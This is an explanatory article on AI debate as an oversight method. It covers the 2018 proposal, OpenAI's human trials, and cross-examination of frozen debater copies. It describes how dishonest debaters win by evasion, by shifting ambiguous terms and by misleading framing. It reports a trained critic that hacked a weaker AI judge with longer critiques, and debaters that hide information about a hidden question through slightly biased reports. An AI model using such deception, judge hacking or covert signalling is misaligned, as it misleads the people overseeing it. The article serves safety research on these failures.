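# Cross-examination, commitment and market making in AI debate

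## How AI debate works and how a stronger debater can game it

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question before a judge, which may be a person or a weaker AI model and knows less about the subject than they do. The judge picks a winner, and the debaters learn from that verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit of training on human ratings. Ratings are less reliable when raters understand the answer poorly, as they may with a thousand-page proof.

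The judge is also the method's weak point, because a debater that knows far more than the judge can sometimes win with a wrong answer. Much of the later work on the rules of debate tries to prevent this.

### The game of 2018

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads this exchange, called the transcript, and names a winner. The transcript's length matters because the method has to use little of the judge's time. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

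The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, because the method needs each debater to have an incentive to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but thought this would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, so the two could settle on a shared story that sounds consistent but is false.

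Nobody assigns sides in the original game, and the debaters may even give the same answer. For analysis and experiments, researchers usually assign an honest debater to defend the best answer truthfully and a dishonest debater to defend a worse one using whatever tactics work. If the honest debater beats every dishonest strategy, honesty is the best way to play, and a model trained long enough on winning debates should end up honest.

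Both debaters are normally copies of the same model. This keeps them evenly matched, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Gaming the debate therefore depends on how much stronger the debaters are than the judge.

After training, users can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate. Reading one debate and believing the winner is a different and weaker procedure. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a single win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered. Training on many debates is supposed to produce opponents who do both.

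### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues base their whole scheme on the claim that, in debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Adding up a list of numbers shows why that might be true.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8 and 6, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The true total is 64, but the dishonest debater answers 66. It must support this with a total for each half of the list, and the two totals must come to 66 or the judge will notice. Suppose it gives 33 for the first four numbers and 33 for the last four. The honest debater knows that the last four come to 31, so it disputes that half and accepts the other. The dishonest debater must then split the disputed half, and it gives 17 for the pair 14 and 3, and 16 for the pair 8 and 6. The honest debater disputes the 16. The judge adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and rules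 against the dishonest debater.

The judge has done three small additions. If a claimed total is false, the claimed sum of at least one half is also false, so the honest debater can always direct the debate to a half with an error. Each split halves the part of the list in dispute, so for a list of about a million numbers the judge would need around twenty additions. Continuing the debate on one disputed sub-claim in this way is called recursion.

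The same procedure protects an honest debater who is defending a total, because whichever half the opponent challenges, the dispute ends at a pair that adds up correctly. The judge never checks the parts of the list that nobody challenged, and instead assumes that an opponent who wants to win would have attacked them if they were wrong.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. The debaters halve the disputed range until the judge has to test only a single number. The idea also applies to less tidy questions. *AI safety via debate* treats a debate as one path through a huge tree of possible points and counterpoints, and compares it to a game of Go. A novice who can't find the best move can still count the score at the end of a game between two strong players. In a programming example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an argument over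 a complicated code change narrows to which version of a library the live system runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

For debate to work, one exposed flaw has to decide the outcome, even if the loser made other good points. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unintuitive. A judge who sees a debater lose on a small point may still believe that debater's more stirring point, which nobody refuted.

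To find the limits of the method in principle, Irving and colleagues turned to complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory that solving them takes. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. On its own, such a judge can answer only what it can work out for itself, a class of problems called P. If an AI system may show it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, the class NP. (A large sudoku is hard to fill in and easy to check.)

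An opponent who can reply adds more. Write $H(q,x,y)$ for the judge's verdict on question $q$ after one debater says $x$ and the other replies $y$. The first debater can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when some statement $x$ survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns belongs here. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

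The judge can decide a debate without reading all of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single step as wrong. If the computation is built from $s$ logic gates, the judge reads about $\log_2 s$ bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more to check it, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

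Both results assume optimal play, meaning each debater finds the best available statement at every turn, even if that requires searching exponentially many continuations. Irving and colleagues offered the complexity results as analogies and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2018 protocol as one for debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters can run into an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both know is wrong but in which neither can find the faulty step.

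The theorem also idealizes the judge. Whoever applies it can choose a judge that suits the problem, and that judge reads each statement in one fixed way, regardless of tone or length. People and language models don't judge this way. When a judge has weaknesses, optimal play includes exploiting them.

### Three ways to win with a wrong answer

One way to game a debate is to change position partway through. Irving and colleagues write that "agents which switch arguments admit defeat and lose", and illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the argument goes on. But if Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii instead, she should lose, because she would have conceded that Bali is better than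 Alaska.

They also measured how much a liar gains from being free to switch answers. Two game-playing programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal single pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. When the liar had to stick to a false digit named in advance, the honest player won 85.2% of games with four pixels and 88.9% with six. When the liar could win with any wrong digit the classifier chose, those figures fell to 59.7% and 74.4%. The drop is large, although this is a toy game in which nobody can lie about a pixel.

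Alice's switch to Hawaii is easy to punish because everyone can see it. A debater can also hide a switch in the meaning of a single word. For example, the dishonest debater could now claim that the eight numbers in the earlier list total 78. It could split this into 47 for the numbers "up to 14" and 31 for the numbers "from 14 on". The judge would confirm that 47 and 31 make 78.

If the honest debater disputes the 47, its opponent replies that "up to 14" includes the 14, and that 7, 12, 5, 9 and 14 do make 47. If the honest debater disputes the 31, its opponent replies that "from 14 on" includes the 14, and that 14, 3, 8 and 6 do make 31. Both replies are true, but the total counts the 14 twice. Either way, the debate narrows to a true statement about one part, and a judge who decides on that statement rewards a wrong total.

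Nothing in the bare game stops this. The remark about switching describes how a good judge should treat a visible change of answer, and here the answer is 78 from start to finish. With eight numbers the honest debater can point out the double counting in a sentence. With a physical concept that takes a page to pin down, and a transcript with room for a few lines, it may never manage to. Cross-examination, which means putting questions to frozen copies of the opponent and quoting their answers to the judge, targets these shifts: a frozen copy is the debater saved as it was when it made a statement, so it cannot know which meaning will be convenient later. (In theory the device also takes debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.)

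A debater can also avoid taking a position. The summing example works only because the dishonest debater gives totals for the two halves, which the 2018 rules do not require. It could instead repeat that the total is 66, call the request for a breakdown unclear, or ask its own question, leaving the honest debater with no false sub-claim to pursue. People who played the dishonest side in OpenAI's early trials did much the same.

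Judges shouldn't punish every refusal to answer, because some questions are too hard to settle. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They also saw that debate becomes useless if that plea works on every question. An evasive debater can use the same allowance to avoid answering. Commitment rules aim to prevent evasion by letting a debater's earlier statements limit what it may later say or earn, so that early vagueness puts it at a disadvantage later.

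The remaining way to win is to influence the judge without changing the argument. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. This bias gives a dishonest debater an early advantage if it opens with a popular falsehood.

Some evidence suggests that debate can move people away from such beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% on their prior beliefs to 57.6% after a debate, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such gain. Judges were still wrong more than two times in five after a debate, and the study casts doubt on whether debate helps weaker AI judges.

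Debaters can discover a judge's weaknesses without being told about them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer, and the critic eventually won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The model had solved nearly two thirds of these problems before this training, so the critic must have persuaded the judge to reject many correct answers. A limit of up to 150 words on critiques stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues concluded that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training without restrictions on the players.

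A word limit deals with one weakness that someone happened to notice. As a more general check, Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement still swings the judge to the other side near the end, the debate is not working. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) targets the judge's passing reactions by basing the reward on changes in belief. One model, the market maker, predicts what the judge will finally think, and another, the trader, is rewarded for moving that prediction. The trader should therefore get no reward for a trick that the next argument would undo.

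## What the first human debates showed

Language models in 2019 could not argue hard questions well enough for researchers to study these tricks, so a team at OpenAI had people play the debaters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had called for such work, arguing that the limits of machine learning should not hold back research on how people interact with alignment methods.

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving led the work in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano et al., 2020) compares an AI debater to a hired physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to be careful and some reason to give convincing wrong answers. Rules that make human experts answer honestly might also work for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. If researchers can't find such rules for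 people, training very capable AI systems on open-ended questions will probably be hard too.

The team published a record of trial and error, with examples. Neither their first report nor the December 2020 follow-up gives the share of debates that judges got right, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. Barnes played both sides in at least one debate, and she told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what they did. This informality casts more doubt on the team's successes than on its failures. A dishonest debater only has to win with a trick once to show that the rules are flawed, but a trained AI system might still find a way around a new rule even if a handful of colleagues failed to do so in a few months.

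### Debaters, questions and judges

Each debate had an honest and a dishonest debater, both of whom understood the question well, and a judge who didn't. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by L. C. Epstein that require a careful understanding of concepts but very little calculation. One question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

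The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in short quotations. They settled on physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts, as a person supervising a very capable AI system would. They avoided formal mathematics, where they already expected debate to work.

Suitable questions were hard to find. Smart, attentive judges had to get them wrong often, while the debaters had to get them right reliably and understand why. A question about the behaviour of slinkies failed because, although videos show what a slinky does, neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a good explanation for it. With other questions, the team noticed while building the dishonest case that the wording was incomplete and that the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable.

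A debate could turn into an argument over what the puzzle's author had in mind, which has little to do with whether debate works. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a later remedy, a person called the question-definer, whom debaters could ask what the original question meant. This person's answer was final. The question-definer knew about as much physics as a judge, could read other puzzles from the same set to see what simplifications were normal, and saw neither the debate nor the correct answer.

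The first plan for judging was more like a standard experiment. Debaters would take turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and the team would show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The easier one was workers' accuracy when they saw only the question. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support either the correct answer or a wrong one.

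The team dropped this plan. The workers hurried, even after screening, but debates were also unreliable when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could talk to the debaters, so careless judging was not the main problem. Barnes and colleagues therefore stopped measuring small differences and set a demanding target. Judges should find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. Everyone involved should also feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. Until their rules came close to this target, the team would mostly test on themselves, find out what went wrong, change the rules and try again.

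This was quicker than collecting statistics, and probably sensible while failures were so easy to find. But dropping the baselines meant that the published results couldn't show whether judges did better with a debate than with one explanation, a comparison that became central to later studies.

In 2020 the team went back to using outside judges and again had trouble with their quality. Workers from Positly, a service that recruits people for online studies, judged poorly, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team wrote a short screening test and selected people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement excluded judges who might have solved the puzzle without the debate.

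Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020) invited outsiders to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. She wanted people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception", and who believed that some dishonest strategy should win. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. The plan was to start with a small pilot, then bring in more people or offer prizes if the rules held up. The December follow-up contains no tally of wins from this test.

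### How dishonest debaters won in free text

The first failure was evasion. In free text, the honest debater often couldn't steer the argument towards the flaw in the other side's case. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater got the dishonest debater to agree on a simple case, then asked whether the answer would change if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to know what "density varying" meant and asked a question of their own to take control of the conversation.

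Judges struggled to remember which objections a debater had answered and which had been evaded. Many debates ended with each side repeating slightly different versions of its most compelling point.

Barnes didn't think closer reading would solve the problem, though it might have caught more of these dodges. She asked Filan to imagine listening to two physicists argue about something he didn't understand at all, each saying that the other had made a mistake. Even a careful listener wouldn't know which accusation to pursue. The debaters know which mistake is real, so she wanted rules that used their knowledge. Under the rules she later favoured, a debater gives up a small part of its score for the right to choose where the debate continues.

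The dishonest debater could also win by presenting its framework first. It would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown, so the honest debater had no false claim to attack. Barnes and colleagues noticed that the honest debater seemed to do worse when it could only criticize the dishonest side's compelling case, and better when it built a positive argument itself.

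Evan Hubinger pointed out that in policy debate, an American form of competitive debating, attacking a case and building one are not equally easy. The team also worried that speaking first or last might be an advantage in itself, though they don't report measuring this. The worry looks justified. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had its AI debaters argue simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges could be biased towards the second speaker.

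The team later responded to the misleading framework by adding a question to every round about which side's overall answer was better, given all the answers so far. If the dishonest debater's claims were true but didn't support its conclusion, the honest debater could continue the debate on that question and explain why they didn't.

### Stricter formats and the problem of ambiguity

Barnes and colleagues made the debate symmetrical to deal with evasion and with the advantages of going first. Both debaters would move at the same time, make a positive argument, and attack the other's. The researchers also made recursion an explicit rule.

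In the version the team thought most promising at the start of 2020, each debater wrote an argument of two to four claims. The argument and the statement it supported could total at most 250 characters. Each debater then wrote objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. The other debater could concede an objection, which then became part of their argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The team had not settled how to choose it, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. The debate ended when the rounds ran out or no challenged objection remained. The judge then decided the last round, and its winner won the debate.

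Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so a single clear lie or misleading statement should lose the debate, and anything both debaters agreed on could count as true. Looking for evidence of a lie is easier than weighing two large arguments against each other. The team was less sure how judges should treat a conceded objection. They told judges to assume it was probably a good one but thought this was not quite right, because a debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection with a better chance than that, even a weak one.

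The team originally asked judges whether a claim was true, but some claims were hard to classify. "The king of France is bald," for example, could be considered false because France has no king, or neither true nor false. By December 2020 the team was instead asking judges which of two answers to a question was better. This also gave an honest debater credit for saying "probably" when an opponent was overconfident.

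These rules made questions harder to avoid, but they exposed the problem of ambiguity, as with the double-counted 14 in the adding example. Barnes and colleagues illustrate their format with a similar debate about prime numbers, in which the verdict depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

Recursion makes ambiguity worse because it separates a small piece of an argument from most of its context. That context would have shown which meaning the debater needed.

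Precommitment, or requiring debaters to state their claims before the argument begins, had the same problem. A dishonest debater who had committed to a sentence could still choose what it meant. Barnes told Filan that she had considered a stronger version, in which debaters would list every claim they might want to use and could then make moves only by pointing to the list. She gave it up as unworkable because the argument could branch in too many directions, and an opponent would look for questions that nothing on the list could answer.

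### The iceberg

The clearest case of ambiguity came from a problem related to the ice-cube puzzle. neorich gives Epstein's version in *Icebergs in Baths*, a physics forum thread. Three baths are full to the brim, and an iceberg floats in each. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one contains unfrozen water and one contains a railway spike. What happens to the water level when the icebergs melt?

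According to the book, the first two baths stay exactly full and the level in the third falls. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and melted ice adds that same weight of water back. The air bubble changes nothing. If you imagine moving it to the top of the iceberg and popping it, the weight stays the same, so the water level does too. (The spike is different because it sinks, and once it rests on the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume.)

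In the OpenAI debates, the dishonest debater argued that the first bath overflows because the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, which increases its displacement. This argument has two sub-claims, that the iceberg's displacement increases and that, if it does, the water spills over.

"The iceberg's displacement" can mean the space below the waterline taken up by the ice and air together, or by the ice alone. Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms and the bubble, which lies below the waterline, holds 100 litres of air. The air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg floats with 900 litres under the surface, 800 of ice and 100 of air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice settles until 900 litres of ice are under the surface.

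| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | "It increases" | "If it increases, the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 800 litres | 900 litres | True | False |
| Ice and air together | 900 litres | 900 litres | False | True |

The argument fails because neither meaning makes both sub-claims true. But the dishonest debater never has to defend both sub-claims at once. If the honest debater disputes the increase, the dishonest debater can say they meant the ice alone, which does sink lower. If the honest debater disputes the spill, the dishonest debater can say they meant the ice and air together, and a brim-full bath does overflow if that total goes up.

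The honest debater can see what the opponent is doing but has trouble explaining it to the judge. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the honest debater has to say that the opponent earlier used the phrase to argue for a spill, which requires the total displacement to increase, and is now defending only an increase for the ice. Their wording takes about 220 of the 250 characters allowed, which leaves almost no room for the honest debater's own case. It also requires the judge to compare the current round with an earlier one after being told to concentrate on the current one. In the team's experience, such explanations might sometimes work, but not reliably.

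A judge who ruled against anyone who spoke ambiguously would punish both sides, because the honest debater will also be ambiguous in 250 characters.

There are more than two meanings to sort out. "Displacement" could refer to the volume of ice under water or to the water that the ice's weight pushes aside, and an iceberg also displaces air. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. The effect of air confused neorich, who had read the book's answer and still thought that the first bath should go down because the trapped air weighs something and then floats away. Another user had to explain that air at the same density as its surroundings makes no difference. A judge with 10 minutes and a few short claims is in a worse position than neorich was, and Barnes and colleagues expected the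 problem to grow with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

They compare the trick to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, named after a type of medieval castle with an open courtyard (the bailey) next to a fortified mound (the motte). Someone who commits the fallacy argues for a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenge has passed. In general terms, the dishonest debater asserts a statement $X$ and says that $X$ implies the answer $Y$. But $X$ is ambiguous, with one reading that is true but doesn't imply $Y$ and another that implies $Y$ but is false.

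In an ordinary conversation, a listener may catch this because the speaker has to retreat and return in front of the same person. Recursion removes that protection because the debate follows one sub-claim and drops the other, so the judge hears only one of the two defences, and that one is correct.

If there were only two possible meanings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent intended. Barnes and colleagues thought this would fail when a concept needed more explanation than the judge could read, because every clarification would leave at least two meanings open and the dishonest debater could keep choosing between them.

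### What the team tried, and what nobody has tried with people

The team added cross-examination in response to the iceberg example. It lets the honest debater ask a saved copy of the opponent whether "displacement" includes the air. People can't be copied, so the team had to approximate this. In one version, debaters replayed part of the debate whenever an answer was surprising. In another, a teammate who had not seen the later rounds would answer, but the team had not yet tested that version when they first described it.

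Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems promising in several practical examples". They don't say how many, or how the same debates went without it, and they were judging a method they had designed. By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano listed evasion and ambiguity among the problems that rule changes had dealt with. This suggests that cross-examination made the old tricks harder for people who knew them well, but it doesn't show that judges reached the 90% target. By then the team had also run into obfuscated arguments, and they had no rule that fixed those.

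There is even less evidence on commitment. Precommitment alone failed because debaters could reinterpret whatever they had committed to. The team came to see cross-examination as a way to get the same benefit without a list of claims.

The 2019 debates could not have tested market making, since Hubinger published *AI safety via market making* in June 2020. The debate rules that Barnes and Christiano described that December do not include it, and no later experiment with people seems to have tested it. The nearest studies record what judges believe before and after an AI debate. One example is *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), which recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. These studies measure a change in belief but have no market maker or trader. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) runs a market of this general kind, with language models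 as the traders.

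## Questioning frozen copies of a debater

In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater could wait to see which sub-claim its opponent attacked before deciding what "displacement" had meant. Cross-examination removes this advantage by asking a copy of the debater from before the attack what it meant by the word.

The idea came from Barnes's failed attempt to have debaters list their claims in advance. She told Filan that Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the knowledge it gained later.

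### The rule

Under the rule Barnes and colleagues describe, a debater picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it. A copy of whoever wrote that text, saved directly after they wrote it, replies. The question and reply can each be at most 200 characters. The questioner may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which reply to show. The question and chosen reply go into the transcript in place of an argument, with a note of who was answering.

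The copies can't communicate with each other. The judge sees only the exchanges that a debater quotes, so debaters can ask far more questions than the judge would have time to read. They can also ask follow-up questions about a reply, for example when it is vague.

In effect, the rule defines what a statement means. Barnes told Filan that a debater's words mean whatever the debater would have said they meant if asked right after writing them. The team used the same definition for questions debaters write during the debate. In the comments on their article, one team member was less sure about the question that starts the debate. A person asks that question, so its meaning depends on how that person would clarify it, and perhaps on things the person doesn't yet know.

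A frozen copy of a language model does not have to be saved during the debate. The model's parameters stay fixed, and its only information about the debate is the text in its input, so a frozen copy is the same model with everything after the statement deleted from that input. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a formal definition in which both debaters and the judge can question independent, non-communicating copies of either debater. The paper suggests running several copies of the model or removing all earlier debate messages from its input. The second method deletes too much to settle what a phrase meant, because the copy needs the text that led up to the phrase.

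Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a stronger version of debate with cross-examination, in which debaters can question an earlier version of the opponent and also inspect its internals with transparency tools.

### Other things called cross-examination

Questioning frozen copies of a debater is like police questioning two suspects in separate rooms, except that both suspects are the same debater at the same moment. The name "cross-examination" is a little misleading, because in a court or a school debating contest the person answering is present throughout and can often see where a line of questions is heading.

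Some debate experiments let the judge question the debaters between rounds. In this "interactive" debate, the judge has to think of the right question without understanding the subject, and the live debaters who answer know everything said so far. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) did not test interactive debate because Khan and colleagues had found that, with a human judge, it did no better than ordinary debate. Their finding has little bearing on frozen copies, because the judge asked the questions and live debaters answered them.

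In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the name "cross-examination" for a procedure in which one debater points to a wrong step in the other's written-out computation, without anyone questioning a copy.

### Why a dishonest debater should lose

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that $X$ is true and that $X$ implies $Y$, and concludes $Y$. The case for cross-examination then goes as follows:

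1. $X$ has at least two meanings, and no single meaning makes both sub-claims true.
2. When the honest debater asks a frozen copy what $X$ means, the copy doesn't know which sub-claim will come under attack.
3. If the copies all give the same meaning, that meaning makes at least one sub-claim false. The honest debater hears the answer first and then attacks that sub-claim.
4. If the copies give different meanings, the honest debater can show the judge two answers that conflict.
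5. If the copies won't settle on a meaning, the honest debater can quote the refusal whenever the opponent relies on $X$.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate moves to the claim that five of them are below 10, when only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, the dishonest debater needs three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10".

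Before choosing an objection, the honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two such primes and quotes the copy's answer.

The copy could instead have said that the range includes 5. Then 5 and 7 would both count and the sub-claim would be true, but the two ranges would overlap. The honest debater would then have attacked the step from the sub-claims to the total, because it counts 5 twice. Either way, the judge reads about a hundred characters of question and answer.

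In the iceberg example, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or of the ice alone. Barnes and colleagues consider three responses.

If the copies usually answer "only ice", the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the claim that the water therefore spills over.

If the copies usually answer "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases, because the air escapes rather than sinking lower in the water.

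The remaining possibility is that the copies refuse to answer or say that neither option is right. In that case, Barnes and colleagues only "hope" that the honest debater can rephrase the question to address the stated concern and, if the copies refuse again, quote that refusal as evidence of evasion.

This third case is the weakest part of the argument. Some questions are badly posed, and "displacement" has meanings that the question leaves out, such as the water pushed aside by the iceberg's weight. A judge who punished every refusal would punish honest debaters for pointing this out. Barnes and colleagues reply that an evasive debater eventually has to say something specific to make its case. If it has told the questioner that claim $C$ is neither true nor false, it shouldn't be able to rely on $C$ later. That works if the later claim is recognisably $C$. A dishonest debater might use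 a slightly different claim, and the judge would then have to decide whether the difference matters.

In harder cases, one question can't remove the ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues call their argument for these cases "hand-wavy", and they thought some dishonest strategy might still break the rule, probably by mixing evasion with inconsistency. But cross-examination has an advantage in these cases over asking the live opponent to clarify. Most of the questioning happens outside the transcript, so a debater can ask many questions to find the detail that matters and show the judge only that detail.

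Consistency also doesn't limit which true things a debater mentions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a formal debate with cross-examination in which one debater reports a probability at every step. The judge has to tolerate small errors, so the debater can bias its reports slightly without losing. The paper shows that, while the verdict stays correct, these biases can convey information about an unrelated hidden question, and the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

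### Asking the same question several times

A dishonest debater could have its copies answer at random, since no single answer would then show a contradiction. Barnes told Filan that the remedy is to ask several times.

Suppose each copy independently answers "only ice" with probability $q$ and "ice and air" with probability $1-q$. The chance that $k$ copies all say "only ice" is $q^k$, and the chance that they all say "ice and air" is $(1-q)^k$. The honest debater therefore gets both answers with probability

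$$1 - q^k - (1-q)^k.$$

For $q = 0.6$ and $k = 5$ this is $1 - 0.078 - 0.010$, or about 0.91.

| Share of copies giving the usual answer | Both answers appear in 2 tries | In 5 tries | In 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | more than 99% |
| 60% | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| 95% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

A debater whose copies agree 99% of the time will probably answer ten questions without a contradiction. But a debater that consistent has nearly committed itself to one meaning, and the honest debater can base its attack on that meaning.

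The honest debater often needs less than this. If the live debater is now defending "ice and air", one copy that says "only ice" is enough to show a change. With $q = 0.6$, the probability that at least one of five copies will say "only ice" is $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 0.99.

The same arithmetic can hurt an honest debater. If its copies misread a question one time in twenty, an opponent who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting two conflicting answers. The rules let the opponent choose which replies to quote, so the judge can't tell a debater that rarely slips from one that changes its answer half the time. Showing the judge how many copies gave each answer would help and would take only a few characters.

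These figures also assume that the copies answer independently. If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, asking again gives no new information, although the debater is fully committed to that reply.

### Stand-ins for people, who can't be copied

Barnes and colleagues describe two ways for human debaters to approximate the rule.

One approach is backtracking in good faith. Suppose the honest debater expects the opponent to mean "only ice" and so attacks the claim about the spill. Under cross-examination, the opponent instead answers "ice and air". Because this answer was a surprise, the two return to the round where the phrase appeared. The opponent confirms the answer, and the honest debater may now attack the other sub-claim. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, both sides must have been able to predict every cross-examination answer they wanted to use.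 This has the same effect as committing to those answers at the start.

This method depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could backtrack forever. It also works better if the debaters tell each other beforehand how they intend to answer. Barnes and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume good faith when they already believed that a rule would give AI systems the right incentives and only needed a way for people to act it out. This assumption is fair for testing whether honest debaters can use the answers to win, but it means the method can't show whether the rule would restrain a debater who acts in bad faith.

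The other method uses two teams of two, debater A with partner A\* and debater B with partner B\*. The partners leave the room while A and B debate and write as many notes as they like about what they mean. Both debaters can read these notes, but the judge can't.

Suppose B wrote about "displacement" in round 2, and in round 5 A asks what the word meant. If B's answer seems designed for the current argument, A can challenge it. B\* then reads the debate and the notes only up to round 2 and answers the same question. A\* reads the whole debate and both answers, then guesses which answer came from B\*. If the guess is right, A's team wins the debate outright.

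If B has kept to one meaning and recorded it clearly, the two answers should look alike, and A\* should do no better than chance at telling them apart. If B has changed the meaning, its answer will suit round 5 better than the other answer does, and A\* should guess right more than half the time.

Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method when they proposed it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a simpler version in which the absent teammate reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the questions directly. They noted that this version gives debaters a reason to write clear notes, but they reported no results for it.

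### Objections to the team version

Commenters on the article found problems with the team version. The most serious is that a team can benefit from a baseless challenge, because A\* can guess blindly and be right half the time. A dishonest team with a 10% chance of persuading the judge could raise its chance to 50% by challenging, which would lower its honest opponent's chance from 90% to 50%. Making a team lose the debate if it guesses wrong doesn't help, because a team that expects to lose still prefers even odds. One commenter called this problem fatal and said that a baseless challenge should have only a tiny chance of winning.

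Cancelling the challenge when the answers are identical leaves other problems. A challenge lets a second member of the challenging team read the whole debate, so a team may want to challenge just to inform that member. If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team may use it early so that the honest team can't.

The commenter who called the even odds fatal also proposed a repair. A asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, B and B\* answer separately, and A wins if their answers differ. This removes the guess and the need for A\*. But the commenter saw that A could ask a question so abstruse and irrelevant to the debate that two honest partners might well disagree. Their example was a more sophisticated version of the question about a tree falling in a forest. If each partner says yes with probability $p$, they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which reaches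 one half when $p$ is one half, so A again has even odds of winning.

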